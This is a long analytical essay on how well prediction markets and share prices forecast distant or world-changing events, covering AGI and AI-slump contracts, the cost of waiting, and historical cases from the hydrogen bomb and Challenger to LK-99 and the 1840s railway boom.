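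The argument requires the other traders to know that manipulation is likely and roughly which way it tends to push prices. They also need enough money to bet against it, and there must be something they can learn through research. Research is unlikely to reveal much about a question that nobody can yet answer, however large the reward.

Field evidence on how long manipulation affects prices is mixed. For *Manipulating political stock markets* (2006), Strumpf and Rhode made random trades in the Iowa market in 2000 that added up to 2% of its volume. They also studied a trader who made a series of large bets on Tradesports in 2004, apparently to make one candidate look stronger. Prices moved in both cases but soon returned close to their earlier levels. In a 2025 study, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, where people bet play money, and found that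 the effects had only partly faded after 60 days. Markets with more traders were harder to move. Neither experiment supports the claim that manipulation improves accuracy, since both measured only how quickly prices recovered.

One real-money case also suggests that traders don't always correct mispricing quickly. In the last two weeks of the 2012 presidential campaign, a single trader placed about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney on the exchange Intrade, and lost roughly 4 million dollars. Barack Obama's implied chances stayed lower on Intrade than on the British exchange Betfair, although traders could have profited from the gap. The trader may have been a manipulator or just a committed Romney supporter.

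### Trump contracts in 2020 and 2024

The same question arose in October 2024, when Donald Trump's price on Polymarket rose from about 50 cents to over 60. Much of the buying came from four accounts that had bet more than $30 million, and many observers suspected an attempt to make Trump look like the favourite. Polymarket traced the accounts to one French trader, known as Théo, and said it had found no evidence of manipulation. Théo told the *Wall Street Journal* he had no political agenda. He thought polls were missing Trump supporters who would not admit their choice, and he had paid for surveys that asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote.

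Théo won tens of millions of dollars, but one election cannot show whether his information was good. A trader that large makes the price less of a consensus even if he bets according to his real beliefs. If one person with a third of the money puts the chance at 90% and everyone else puts it at 50%, the wealth-weighted average is 63%. Outsiders who saw only the price could not tell whether it reflected private polling, partisan hope or an attempt to influence voters.

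Prices after the 2020 election are easier to judge. News organisations declared Joe Biden the winner on November 7, yet later that month contracts on Trump still cost 10 cents or more on PredictIt. Trump was challenging the result in court, so his chance was not quite zero, but few legal experts thought he could succeed.

Trading costs explain part of the price. PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals. A trader who deposited money just to bet on Biden would have lost money, even though Biden won, by paying more than about 94.5 cents for a contract. Trump contracts could therefore have stayed at 5 or 6 cents even if everyone depositing money for this bet was certain that Biden had won. PredictIt's $850 limit also kept traders who were willing to bet against Trump at 10 cents from betting much.

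Costs explain why the price stayed high, but not why anyone bought Trump contracts at 10 cents. Some buyers probably believed that the courts would overturn the result, and others may have wanted a long shot on the outcome they hoped for. Before the vote, Biden's supporters could offset this kind of optimism with their own. Afterwards, they had little room to overestimate his chance of winning because it was already close to 100%. When an event is nearly impossible, almost all errors in judging its probability raise the price.

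Cryptocurrency exchanges had no such betting limits, but Trump contracts stayed expensive there too. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, bet about $300,000 against Trump and earned roughly 18%. He later wrote that others had stayed out because the bets were technically awkward and tied up their money for months. He also thought that many well-informed people doubted their judgement and assumed that other traders must know something they did not.

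## Why are prediction markets weak on distant and world-changing events?

A bet on a distant technology can tie up money for a decade, compared with a few months for Buterin's bet against Trump. Even a trader who knows the exact odds may earn less over that decade than someone who buys government bonds.

Suppose a contract pays one dollar if a technology works within ten years. The true probability is 4%, and safe bonds earn 5% a year, so a dollar in bonds grows to about $1.63 over the ten years. A Yes contract pays 4 cents on average, so it beats bonds only if it costs less than 4/1.63, or about 2.5 cents. A No contract pays 96 cents on average, so it beats bonds only if it costs less than 96/1.63, or about 59 cents, which means Yes has to cost more than 41 cents. If Yes costs between 2.5 and 41 cents, a trader who knows the true probability expects to earn more from bonds than from correcting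 the price.

If the technology has a 4% chance of succeeding, for example, a Yes price of 20 cents is five times what it should be. A trader who buys No for 80 cents expects to get 96 cents back in ten years, a return of 1.8% a year. Bonds would turn the same 80 cents into $1.30 over that time. Even a trader who was certain of failure would stay away, because a guaranteed dollar in ten years is worth only 61 cents today.

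In general, if the true probability is *p*, the safe interest rate is *r* and the contract pays after *T* years, informed traders have no reason to act while the price *P* satisfies

$$\frac{p}{(1+r)^{T}}<P<1-\frac{1-p}{(1+r)^{T}}.$$

The table shows how the range widens for an event with a 4% chance when bonds pay 5%.

| Years until the contract pays | Prices that informed traders leave alone |
|---|---|
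| 1 | 3.8 to 8.6 cents |
| 2 | 3.6 to 12.9 cents |
| 5 | 3.1 to 24.8 cents |
| 10 | 2.5 to 41.1 cents |
| 20 | 1.5 to 63.8 cents |

A trader can avoid waiting for the market to resolve by selling early. If Yes falls from 20 cents to 10 within a year, a trader who bought No at 80 cents can sell it at 90 for a 12.5% gain. But other traders have to push the price down first, and they face the same cost of waiting.

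Waiting also hurts one side of the market more than the other. If Yes is worth 20 cents but sells for 18, a buyer expects to make 2 cents on 18, or 11%. If Yes is worth 18 cents but sells for 20, a trader has to put 80 cents into No to make the same 2 cents, a return of only 2.5%. Traders therefore have less reason to correct overpriced long shots than underpriced ones. The economist Werner Antweiler showed in 2012 that this pushes distant prices towards 50 cents, the pattern that Page and Clemen, and later Le, found in real markets.

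### Paying interest on positions

An exchange can reduce the cost of waiting by paying interest on the money traders have in contracts. In the ten-year example, interest of 5% on each position would eliminate the range if the price stays the same until the end and traders reinvest the interest at 5%. Interest of 3.5% would narrow the range to 3.4 to 19 cents.

The two largest exchanges now pay interest on some open positions. Kalshi began paying 4.05% on cash and open positions in October 2024. In December 2026, it paid 3.50% to US users with an average balance of at least $250, and it can change the rate at any time. As of March 2026, Polymarket paid 4% on only 13 events, none of which concerned AI. All were political, such as the 2028 presidential election and whether Vladimir Putin would leave office before 2027.

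Interest at these rates may not be enough to make very long bets worthwhile. Kalshi has a contract on whether Elon Musk will visit Mars before August 2099. In April 2026, a "No" share cost about 90 cents, so a correct bet against the trip would gain about 10 cents, possibly after decades. Even with that gain and 3.5% interest, the bettor would after six or seven years fall behind someone earning 5% on bonds.

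Few long contracts have ended since the policy began, so real markets don't yet provide enough evidence of how well it works. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) uses simulated markets instead. Each market had ten traders run by the language model GPT-5.2, half told to tolerate high risk and half medium risk. Every trader started with $10,000 and saw 200 random draws that gave imperfect evidence of the event's true probability, which was either 5% or 95%. After ten rounds of trading, the traders divided their remaining cash between a safe asset paying 4% a year and a risky one paying 10% on average. Maresca ran 100 markets under each of four conditions.

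| Wait and interest | Average error of the final price | Share of wealth in contracts | Gap between buying and selling prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four days, no interest | 2.0 points | 75% | 1.3 cents |
| Two years, no interest | 2.8 points | 17% | 2.7 cents |
| Four days, with interest | 2.0 points | 74% | 1.1 cents |
| Two years, with interest | 2.1 points | 62% | 2.3 cents |

The longer wait added 0.72 percentage points to the error, and interest removed about 83% of that increase. An extended version of Antweiler's model had predicted an error of about 6 points, so Maresca suggests that earlier research may have overstated the problem.

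That conclusion seems too strong. The cost of waiting stops informed traders from correcting a wrong price, but hardly anyone in these markets would have pushed the price far from the truth, because all ten traders had good evidence and none had a favourite outcome. Maresca also left out cautious traders, because they rarely bet in trial runs, and this probably made the long markets look better than they otherwise would have. The drop in holdings from 75% to 17% is more worrying, because enthusiasts can more easily distort the price in a market that informed traders have mostly left.

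### What counts as artificial general intelligence?

Interest does not help if a contract pays out on the wrong event. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work, but there is no agreed test for it. Exchanges have avoided the problem by listing contracts on announcements.

Neither Kalshi's nor Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI will announce that it has attained AGI defines the term. Kalshi's contract pays if the announcement comes by the end of 2029, with OpenAI as the source for the ruling, according to Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*. That undated listing shows prices of 44 cents for this contract, 26 cents for an announcement before 2028 and 15 cents for one before 2027. Polymarket's contract, whose terms appear on Struct, requires an announcement by OpenAI or an official representative by the end of 2026. It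 relies mainly on official information from the company but also allows for "a consensus of credible reporting".

When the Kalshi contract cost 53 cents in March 2026, Kalshi described AGI as OpenAI's agents "outperforming humans in essentially all cognitive areas". But the contract would pay if OpenAI announced AGI without having such agents, and would not pay if OpenAI had them but didn't announce it, or if a rival built them first.

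A price of 44 cents is therefore compatible with very different beliefs about the technology. Suppose traders see a 20% chance that OpenAI builds AGI in time. If they expect it to announce AGI 80% of the time after a success and 35% of the time otherwise, the contract is worth 16 + 28 = 44 cents. Now suppose they see an 80% chance of success, but expect an announcement only 50% of the time after a success and 20% of the time otherwise. The contract is again worth 40 + 4 = 44 cents.

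The forecasting site Metaculus, where users compete for points, has a question with much stricter terms. A single system must pass a long conversation test, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car. Outsiders can check each of these, but AI could transform research and office work years before a robot can build the car.

Somebody also has to rule on the outcome. On Polymarket, a proposed outcome becomes final unless a user challenges it. Holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on contested cases (*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, 2026). *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counts 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposed outcomes, or about 1%. But the result is usually obvious in the sports, cryptocurrency and election markets that dominate Polymarket, so the rate for contracts on AGI could be much higher.

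### Small markets on exchanges that may not last

By June 2026, 504 people had traded Polymarket's AGI contract, for a total of about $78,000. Far more money goes into questions with quick answers. Drew reports in *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets* that bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million in one week. The forecasting column *Mantic Monday* describes a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would tweet in a week. Gouker (2026) reports in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* that total trading on Kalshi came to about $142 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

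The magazine Asterisk found a few dozen markets on AI in early 2026, with $25 million in total volume. Most were about which company would have the best model on a certain date. Kalshi settles its weekly version using Arena, a leaderboard that is based on users' votes and that many AI experts do not trust. Asterisk concluded that these markets were not good enough to help anyone choose a supplier or write a regulation.

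Low volume may be a particular problem for distant questions. Asterisk found that among markets lasting at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but it found no significant relationship between trading and accuracy in shorter markets. More trading may improve accuracy, but traders may also prefer questions that are easier to forecast.

Traders also have to trust that the exchange will still exist when the contract ends. Intrade, the largest prediction market of its day, stopped trading in 2013 after finding irregularities in its accounts. If an exchange has a 3% chance each year of collapsing without paying, it has a 74% chance of surviving ten years. Without interest, this risk widens the range of prices that informed traders leave alone in the ten-year example to 1.8–57 cents. This estimate may be too pessimistic, since an exchange that closes in an orderly way can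 return its customers' money.

Contracts on distant events also carry legal risk. Kalshi's two founders face criminal charges in Utah, according to *Kalshi, Utah, And The Consequences Of Playing Chicken With States* (Gouker, 2026). Federal regulators allow Kalshi's sports contracts, which account for most of its trading, but their legality is still in dispute. A court ruling on sports contracts could therefore affect a Kalshi contract on AI in 2035.

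### Kalshi's bet on an AI-driven slump

One AI contract has precise terms and has attracted a lot of money. In February 2026, Citrini Research published a scenario in which AI agents replace white-collar workers, who then cut their spending and fall behind on their mortgages. In the scenario, companies respond to weak demand by investing in more AI, and the stock market crashes in 2027. The financial firm Citadel replied that productivity gains lower prices and raise real incomes. It argued that the scenario would require workers' income to collapse and the owners of capital to spend none of their gains (Fortune, 2026).

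Kalshi's contract pays if at least three of five things happen before July 2028:

- US unemployment exceeds 10%.
- The S&P 500 falls more than 30% from its level when the contract was issued.
- Home values fall more than 10% in a year in any one of six large cities.
- Labour's share of national income falls below 50%.
- Consumer prices are lower than a year earlier.

The price started at around 10 cents and had passed 30 by March, with more than $14 million traded. In June it was 31 cents, according to Solflare's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*.

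None of the five conditions mentions AI. The financial crisis of 2008–09 would have met three of them, because share prices more than halved, house prices collapsed in cities such as Phoenix, and consumer prices fell. Some of the rise in early 2026 may therefore have been unrelated to AI. The Iran war had closed the Strait of Hormuz, and Asterisk reports that the forecast chance of a US recession in 2026 rose from about 25% to 35% as oil prices jumped.

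The price may also include an insurance premium, since the contract pays when many people have lost their jobs and savings. If a dollar would be worth twice as much in such a slump as it would otherwise, a price of 31 cents implies a probability of about 18%. If it would be worth three times as much, the probability is 13%. The wait for payment cannot explain much of the price, because a trader who put the chance at 10% in June could expect No contracts bought at 69 cents to pay 90 cents on average about two years later, a gain of 30%.

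Fears of an immediate slump have since faded. On November 8, Kalshi's traders put the chance of a recession in 2026 at nearly zero (24/7 Wall St., *Kalshi's recession odds hit a record low near 0% for 2026*, 2026). A month earlier, Polymarket's price for the AI bubble bursting by the end of the year was 6 cents (24/7 Wall St., *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year*, 2026). But the Citrini contract runs for 18 months beyond the end of 2026. In June, traders saw only a 16% chance of a recession in 2026 but a 45% chance of one in 2027 (Traders Union, *Kalshi traders price higher U.S. unemployment risk*). They also saw a 47% chance that unemployment would exceed 9% before 2030. Apart from the Covid downturn, only three US recessions since the Second World War have pushed it that high.

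### Betting on the end of the world

The price of a contract on human extinction would be uninformative, because nobody who bet on extinction could spend the payout. The law may also prohibit such contracts. In November 2026, Gouker reported that the US Senate had passed a bill to ban bets on death, assassination and war.

Someone who expects a catastrophe can still bet on it by taking the money in advance, while there is time to spend it. In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid 100 dollars to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who considers extinction likely. Yudkowsky owes Caplan 200 dollars, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not wiped out humanity by January 1, 2030.

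This bet is also a 13-year loan, so its implied probability depends on the interest rate. If Caplan could have earned a real return *r* elsewhere, he should have accepted only if he put the chance of extinction below

$$1-\frac{100\,(1+r)^{13}}{200}.$$

That threshold is 35% at a real return of 2%, 17% at 4%, and about zero at 5.5%. From the terms of the bet alone, a reader can infer only that Caplan's estimate was probably below some threshold.

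Caplan also has to trust Yudkowsky to pay. An exchange would normally require Yudkowsky to deposit 200 dollars, but then he could not spend the 100 dollars he had received, and the bet would be pointless for him. Advance payment therefore works best for small bets between people who trust each other, and it is hard to turn into a market with a public price.

### Conditional markets

Another partial remedy is to break a distant question into steps. For example, traders could bet on whether US unemployment will exceed 10% in 2032 *if* an AI system passes a certain test by the end of 2028. If no system passes, the exchange cancels the trades and refunds everyone. Traders' money is tied up until 2032 only if a system passes, and the price gives a probability for one step.

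An analyst can also infer a conditional probability from two ordinary contracts. If a contract that pays when a system passes the test costs 5 cents, and one that pays when a system passes and unemployment is high costs 2 cents, the implied chance of high unemployment after a pass is 2/5, or 40%. But when prices are this low, an error of up to one cent in each could put the true figure anywhere from 1/6 to 3/4.

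Conditional prices are also easy to misread as evidence of cause and effect. Suppose prices in a market imply lower economic growth if Congress restricts AI. Traders may think the restrictions would slow growth, or that Congress would act only after an AI disaster that had already damaged the economy. This is a serious problem for futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to use such markets to choose policies. It would be less serious if a lottery decided whether a policy went ahead, but few governments would agree to that.

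Conditional markets cannot reveal the chance of extinction either. Metaculus has tried conditional questions, but Asterisk reports that potential users have not adopted them and that technical barriers discourage forecasters.

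## How have markets judged single breakthroughs and sudden dangers?

Prices on AGI or human extinction can't be checked against past outcomes, but share and bond prices during earlier breakthroughs and dangers can. Some of these prices pointed to the right answer before any official did. Others rose sharply on old news or barely moved until days before a disaster.

### The metal in the hydrogen bomb

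In the early 1950s, Armen Alchian, an economist at the US military research institute RAND, asked a colleague which metal the new hydrogen bomb used as fuel, but the colleague refused to tell him. Alchian found the producers of lithium, beryllium, thorium and other candidates in a government yearbook and asked a broker for their share prices. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's shares had shot up. Alchian circulated a memo about this, and the head of RAND told him to withdraw it.

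The memo is lost, but *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) repeated the exercise with old share listings. Alchian's story best fits Castle Bravo on March 1, 1954, the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid lithium fuel.

| Date | Lithium Corporation's share price | What newspapers and magazines had reported |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 1953 | $5.13 | Speculation that hydrogen bombs might use lithium |
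| February 26, 1954 | $8.88 | Lithium is the key to a new hydrogen bomb |
| March 12 | $11.00 | The US has tested an "atomic device" |
| March 23 | $13.13 | The device was a record-breaking hydrogen bomb |
| December 30 | $28.75 | Lithium producers are expanding to meet demand |

The stock rose 461% in 1954, while shares in three other metal producers rose between 61% and 64%. Struby (2024) confirmed the finding with stricter tests in *Explosive returns*, although the results depend somewhat on which period is used to measure normal returns.

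The secret was less well kept than the story suggests. On January 28, 1954, the *Wall Street Journal* described lithium as the key to a new hydrogen bomb and named Lithium Corporation as a producer. Anyone who read it could have reached Alchian's conclusion without looking at share prices. The company's shares rose 49% in January, but Newhard's monthly figures don't show how much of the rise came before the article. The early March gains are more impressive, because the public did not yet know that the US had tested a hydrogen bomb.

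Alchian's account is also unreliable on dates. He remembered the share price rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before the test. The listings show $5.13 at the end of December and nothing above $13 until three weeks after the test. He may have misremembered the prices or written the memo after the test.

Even if traders identified the right metal, they may have overvalued the company. At the end of 1954, its shares were worth about $21 million, or 71 times that year's profit. Sales nearly quadrupled over the next two years, but profit grew by only 23%. Newhard considers the stock's 1954 gains reasonable in hindsight, given the arms race that followed.

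### The Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on January 28, 1986. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, tracked the shares of its four main contractors through the day.

| Company | Role | Share of sales to NASA | Largest fall by 12:06 p.m. | Fall at close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Booster rockets | 18% | Trading halted | 11.9% |
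| Lockheed | Ground support | 9% | 5.1% | 2.1% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | 11% | 8.5% | 3.3% |
| Rockwell | Shuttle and main engines | 12% | 6.1% | 2.5% |

The next day's *New York Times* reported fears of a leak in the fuel tank, which Martin Marietta had made. Two weeks after the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman showed that the material in the booster rockets' seals lost its springiness in the cold. A presidential commission blamed those seals in June, more than four months after traders had singled out Morton Thiokol.

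A sceptical blog post, *Efficient markets and Challenger* (2016), suggests that Thiokol's shares fell furthest simply because the company depended most on the shuttle. Maloney and Mulherin calculate that this dependence would account for a fall of only about 4.5%. They also estimate that the accident eventually cost Thiokol about $200 million, almost exactly what its shares lost that day. That match depends on assuming a 10% profit margin on work that Thiokol lost or did for free, which accounts for most of the estimate. With a 5% margin, the cost would be about $112 million.

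Maloney and Mulherin take the halt in Thiokol's trading, which began 13 minutes after the explosion, as a sign that investors had already identified the company as responsible. But Thiokol normally traded half as many shares a day as Martin Marietta and less than a third as many as Lockheed, so a burst of selling could more easily overwhelm its market. When trading resumed about an hour after the explosion, Thiokol was down 6%, about the same as Rockwell's largest drop and less than Martin Marietta's. Thiokol fell further during the afternoon, while the other three recovered. Investors therefore probably needed hours to single out Thiokol, which is still very fast.

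NASA and Thiokol had known about the problem with the seals for at least a year, and Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching that morning because of the cold. Yet Maloney and Mulherin found no reported trades by company insiders that day, and everyone who sold Thiokol before the halt together avoided only about $114,000 in losses. Junior engineers did not have to report their trades, so the study can't show how the information reached the price. The price also gave no warning of the accident, and Maloney and Mulherin found no unusual trading before this launch or around earlier ones.

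### An old story about a cancer cure

On Sunday, May 3, 1998, the *New York Times* ran a front-page story about two drugs that had eliminated tumours in mice by cutting off the tumours' blood supply. EntreMed, the small company developing them, had closed at about $12 a share on Friday. On Monday it rose as high as $85 and closed at $51.81, adding $509 million to its market value, according to CNNfn's *EntreMed stock skyrockets* (1998). Experts warned in the same report that the drugs might not work in people and could take more than a decade to reach the market.

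Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev pointed out in a 2001 study that *Nature* and the New York Times itself had reported the research more than five months earlier. EntreMed's shares rose 28% to $15.25 at the time but had lost that gain by May. The company's finance chief attributed the May jump to publicity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EntreMed Stock Rides Wave of Optimism About 2 Drugs*.

The May article contained one new item that investors could reasonably have treated as evidence, a prediction by the Nobel laureate James Watson that the scientist behind the drugs would cure cancer within two years. But Watson denied making the prediction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Biotech Stocks Ride Roller Coaster of Publicity*, and the shares still closed above $30 in the three weeks after the jump. They fell 24% in a day that November, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that other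 laboratories could not reproduce the results. Even then, they cost about twice as much as before the May article.

Suppose success would have made EntreMed worth $5 billion and failure would have made it worthless. Ignoring discounting, the implied chance of success rose from about 3% to 13% over one weekend in May. The drugs never became the hoped-for cure, but one failure does not show that 13% was too high. The share price's rise from $12 to $52 is better evidence of a mistake, because the information behind it was already public. If $52 was right, the shares had been priced far too low for months.

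### LK-99 and two prices for the same claim

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but those that work at ordinary pressure need extreme cold. On July 22, 2023, South Korean researchers claimed that a material called LK-99 worked at room temperature and ordinary pressure, and released a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet. Other laboratories soon tried to make it. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) concluded that it was not a room-temperature superconductor and that a copper sulphide impurity explained the odd measurements.

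While laboratories were testing the LK-99 claim, prediction markets offered contracts on whether it would hold up, and investors bought shares in Korean companies they associated with superconductors.

| Period | Prediction-market odds | SuNam share price | Shinsung Delta Tech share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21, before the claim | – | 2,980 won | 12,910 won |
| Early August | 26%, with peaks in the 40s to 50s | 12,610 won | – |
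| Second half of August | 5–10% | 7,330 won | 59,900 won |
| February 2024 | – | – | 114,600 won |

The 26% comes from Polymarket, where traders had bet just over $1 million (Saleem, *The Quest For Ideal Superconductor*). Shares in SuNam, which makes superconducting materials, quadrupled in 17 days (*Superconductor-themed stocks rally on hope for breakthrough finding*). They fell 30% on August 8 amid negative opinions from the US and China (Asia Business Daily, *"Game Over"*), and another 30% on August 17 after *Nature* reported that LK-99 was not a superconductor (Asia Business Daily, *"Not a Superconductor"*).

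Shinsung Delta Tech went up 15% that same day. One of its subsidiaries held shares in the institute behind LK-99, according to Asia Business Daily's *Unstoppable Superconductor Theme*. By December the share price had fallen by more than half from its peak, but in February, long after most scientists had rejected the claim, it was nearly nine times its July level. News that the researchers would present results on a related material helped set off the last rise. Someone who had bet against the company in mid-August would have been right about LK-99 and still seen the share price almost double. South Korea also banned short selling in November 2023, so optimists set the price, as in Miller's argument.

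Most of the other "superconductor" companies had no known connection to superconductors, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Superconductor Theme Stock Rises Again*. In the US, shares in American Superconductor rose about 60% on August 1 (24/7 Wall St.'s *Morning Blast*, 2023). But the company did not own the new material, and Dhaka Tribune's *American Superconductor up 121%* (2023) argued that a real discovery would have badly damaged its business. If so, investors who believed the claim should have sold the stock.

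The prediction markets did much better than the shares, since their odds fell to 5–10% within about five weeks of the claim. It is harder to say whether the earlier odds were reasonable. On July 31, *Surely Nobody’s Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck*, an issue of a forecasting newsletter, described it as reassuring that two large markets agreed to within one percentage point. Four weeks later, *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), from the same newsletter, called the markets "dumb" for believing the claim at all. It argued that the odds had followed media excitement, while physicists were very sceptical. On the play-money site Manifold, people with strong forecasting records placed the largest bets against LK-99, while the largest bets for it came from unknown users. Agreement between markets is weak evidence of accuracy, because the same excitement can affect both.

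To move from a 5% to a 45% chance that the claim was true, a trader would need evidence about 16 times as likely if LK-99 worked as if it did not. A video of a partly floating sample hardly meets that standard, because ordinary magnetic materials can partly float too. Metaculus gave a 10% chance that the *first* replication attempt would succeed (*Will the first independent replication attempt confirm the discovery*, 2023). The other questions allowed any replication to count, so its lower forecast does not show that its forecasters were wiser.

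### Dangers that prices missed

Government bond prices in London held steady for more than three weeks after the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on June 28, 1914. They fell sharply only in late July, around the time of Austria's ultimatum to Serbia, and the London Stock Exchange closed on July 31. In a 2006 study of bond prices from 1843 to 1914, the historian Niall Ferguson found that political crises had moved the market much less after 1880 than before. He considered several possible reasons, including the gold standard and changes in government finances, but concluded that none could explain why investors were so slow to see the war coming.

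Investors had some reason to be calm. Europe's great powers had come through two crises over Morocco, one over Bosnia and two Balkan wars since 1905 without fighting each other. A simple estimate of the chance of something that has not happened on *n* occasions is 1/(*n* + 2), which gives 14% after five occasions. If a general war would take 20% off a bond's price, a 14% chance of war lowers the price by less than 3%. Investors also lacked some of the most important news, because Germany had secretly promised Austria its support in early July.

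In early 2020, by contrast, the most important news was public. China locked down Wuhan on January 23, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a week later. US shares still reached a record high on February 19. After outbreaks in Italy, the S&P 500 lost about 11% in the last week of February, and by March 23 it was 34% below its peak.

Earlier outbreaks, such as SARS in 2003, had done no lasting damage to US shares, so a low initial estimate of the risk was defensible here too. Suppose traders expected a severe pandemic to cut share prices by a third. If its probability rose from 5% to 20%, the index would fall by about 5%. That is close to a normal monthly swing, and good news could easily hide it. The calm in February is therefore compatible with a 20% chance of a severe pandemic, but hardly with a 60% chance, which should have lowered prices by almost a fifth.

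Traders had also taken some notice of the virus. Stefano Ramelli and Alexander Wagner found in 2020 that shares of US companies with more exposure to China had already begun to lag behind others in late January. The S&P 500 was back above its February record by August, after huge support from governments and central banks. Even if traders badly underestimated the epidemic in February, they may have priced shares more sensibly then than in March.

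Falling prices are no easier to interpret when the danger is extreme. Burdekin and Siklos (2022) found that rising uncertainty during the Cuban Missile Crisis lowered share returns in the US, Canada and Mexico by similar amounts. This shows that investors were worried, but not how likely they thought nuclear war was, because a war might also have made the cash from selling shares worthless.

### What separates the cases

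Some people already had decisive information about Challenger's seals, and many people in government and industry knew that lithium mattered for the bomb, so trading could spread what they knew. Nobody knew in May 1998 whether EntreMed's drugs would cure people, and outsiders could not settle the LK-99 claim until laboratories had made and tested the material. Prices in those markets could only reflect opinions, and publicity could move them more easily. Prices also do not reflect information that people hold but do not trade on, as Germany's secret promise shows.

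Precedents helped when they included similar cases. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found that airlines' share prices reacted differently to crashes depending on whether the airline was at fault, and the reaction to Challenger fits that pattern. The precedents for 1914 and 2020 were mostly false alarms, so traders could learn little from them about how a real catastrophe would begin. For LK-99, a long history of failed superconductor claims justified more doubt than many traders showed.

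How directly the event affected the payoff also mattered. Newhard left DuPont and Westinghouse out of the comparison because they were too large and diversified for one metal to move their shares. Lithium Corporation depended on lithium, and blame for the accident threatened Thiokol's future contracts with NASA. By contrast, SuNam's shares had no clear link to LK-99's success, and the S&P 500 depended on government support as well as on the virus.

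The two successes were also easier than most forecasts. Traders had to pick one metal or one contractor from a short list, and comparing the companies largely cancelled out anything that moved all their shares together, such as interest rates or the general mood. Alchian could identify lithium without estimating how likely the bomb was to work. An analyst who wants the probability of a breakthrough has to interpret the level of a price and cannot remove those influences by comparing companies.

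### Why famous cases cannot give an error rate

A random guess among four suspects is right a quarter of the time, so if investigators looked at 20 such accidents, the market would look right in about five by chance alone. An author who wrote up only those five would make the market seem a remarkable forecaster. Lithium and Challenger are famous partly because the prices turned out to be right, and EntreMed is famous because its share price quadrupled in a day. People rarely write about the many times investors read an old story and did nothing.

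Selection also makes markets look worse at foreseeing disasters than they are. Suppose traders correctly give each of 20 outbreaks a 5% chance of becoming a pandemic. On average, one does. The traders were calibrated, but they will seem to have missed the warning in that case, and people will forget the 19 outbreaks that didn't become pandemics.

Researchers can measure how often markets err only if they choose cases without regard to how prices moved. Drug development provides such cases because companies regularly announce trial results. *Biotechnology stock prices before public announcements* (2000) took this approach, recording share prices before and after announcements of late-stage trial results and of verdicts by US regulators' advisory panels. But investors have seen hundreds of drug trials, so even a reliable error rate for drug stocks might not apply to a less familiar kind of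 claim, like LK-99.

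## What did prices get wrong in past technology booms?

Technology booms, unlike drug trials, are too rare for anyone to calculate a reliable error rate, but we can still ask which belief failed. Buyers of shares in a new industry are betting that the technology will work, that it will spread by a certain date, and that the companies they invest in will keep a good part of the profit. Railways in the 1840s and the internet in the 1990s both worked, but people who bought shares near the peak of each boom still lost most of their money because demand grew too slowly or the gains went to others.

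### British railways in the 1840s

In 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, ten times as much as a decade earlier. Good harvests, low interest rates and rising passenger numbers then set off a rush to build. Parliament, which had to approve each line, authorised 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. At the peak of construction in 1847, investors put about £44 million into railways, compared with a national government budget of about £50 million.

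Railway share prices started falling long before construction did. The index in Odlyzko (2010), *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, fell 64%, from 167.9 in July 1845 to 60.5 in October 1849. Charlotte Brontë wrote that her shares in one northern railway, originally priced at £50, had risen to £120 and then fallen to £20.

Odlyzko traces the losses to three errors in the projections for the new lines. Officially, the lines were supposed to earn about 7% a year on the money invested. The last column of the table shows what they would have earned if just one of the projections had been wrong.

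| Projection | Outcome | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|
| Construction costs £100 | About £150 | 4.7% |
| Running costs take 40% of revenue | About 50% | 5.8% |
| Revenue is £100 | £60 to £70 | 4.2% to 4.9% |

No single error was ruinous, but together they cut the return to about 2.5%. British government bonds had paid 3% in 1844.

The revenue forecasts came from "traffic takers", who estimated demand for a new line from the existing traffic on roads and canals. Their forecasts in the 1830s had been about right. More passengers turned up than expected, but they made shorter journeys and often paid less per mile, so revenue only matched the forecasts. By the mid-1840s, however, nearly everyone, including people who opposed the boom, believed that traffic had far exceeded the earlier forecasts. Investors therefore took the new forecasts to be cautious when they were much too high.

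Anyone with access to the railway newspapers could have checked whether revenue had far exceeded the forecasts. Promoters in the 1830s had promised profits of 10 to 15%, but their lines had cost about twice the estimate, which by itself would cut the return to between 5 and 7.5%. Running costs had also been higher than planned. Dividends in 1845 averaged about 5%, so revenue could not have been far above the forecasts.

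Odlyzko concludes that the market was plainly inefficient, but the evidence is weaker for the peak than for the years after it. He thinks investors could have known for certain by mid-1846 that high average returns were impossible, but he calls the case for mid-1845 less conclusive. By mid-1846 prices had already fallen substantially, though they would fall much further. One of his most striking comparisons also exaggerates the error. He infers that investors expected railway revenue to reach £60 million a year by about 1850, and compares this with actual revenue of £15 million in 1852. The £60 million assumed a network of at least 20,000 miles, but companies had built only about 7,000.

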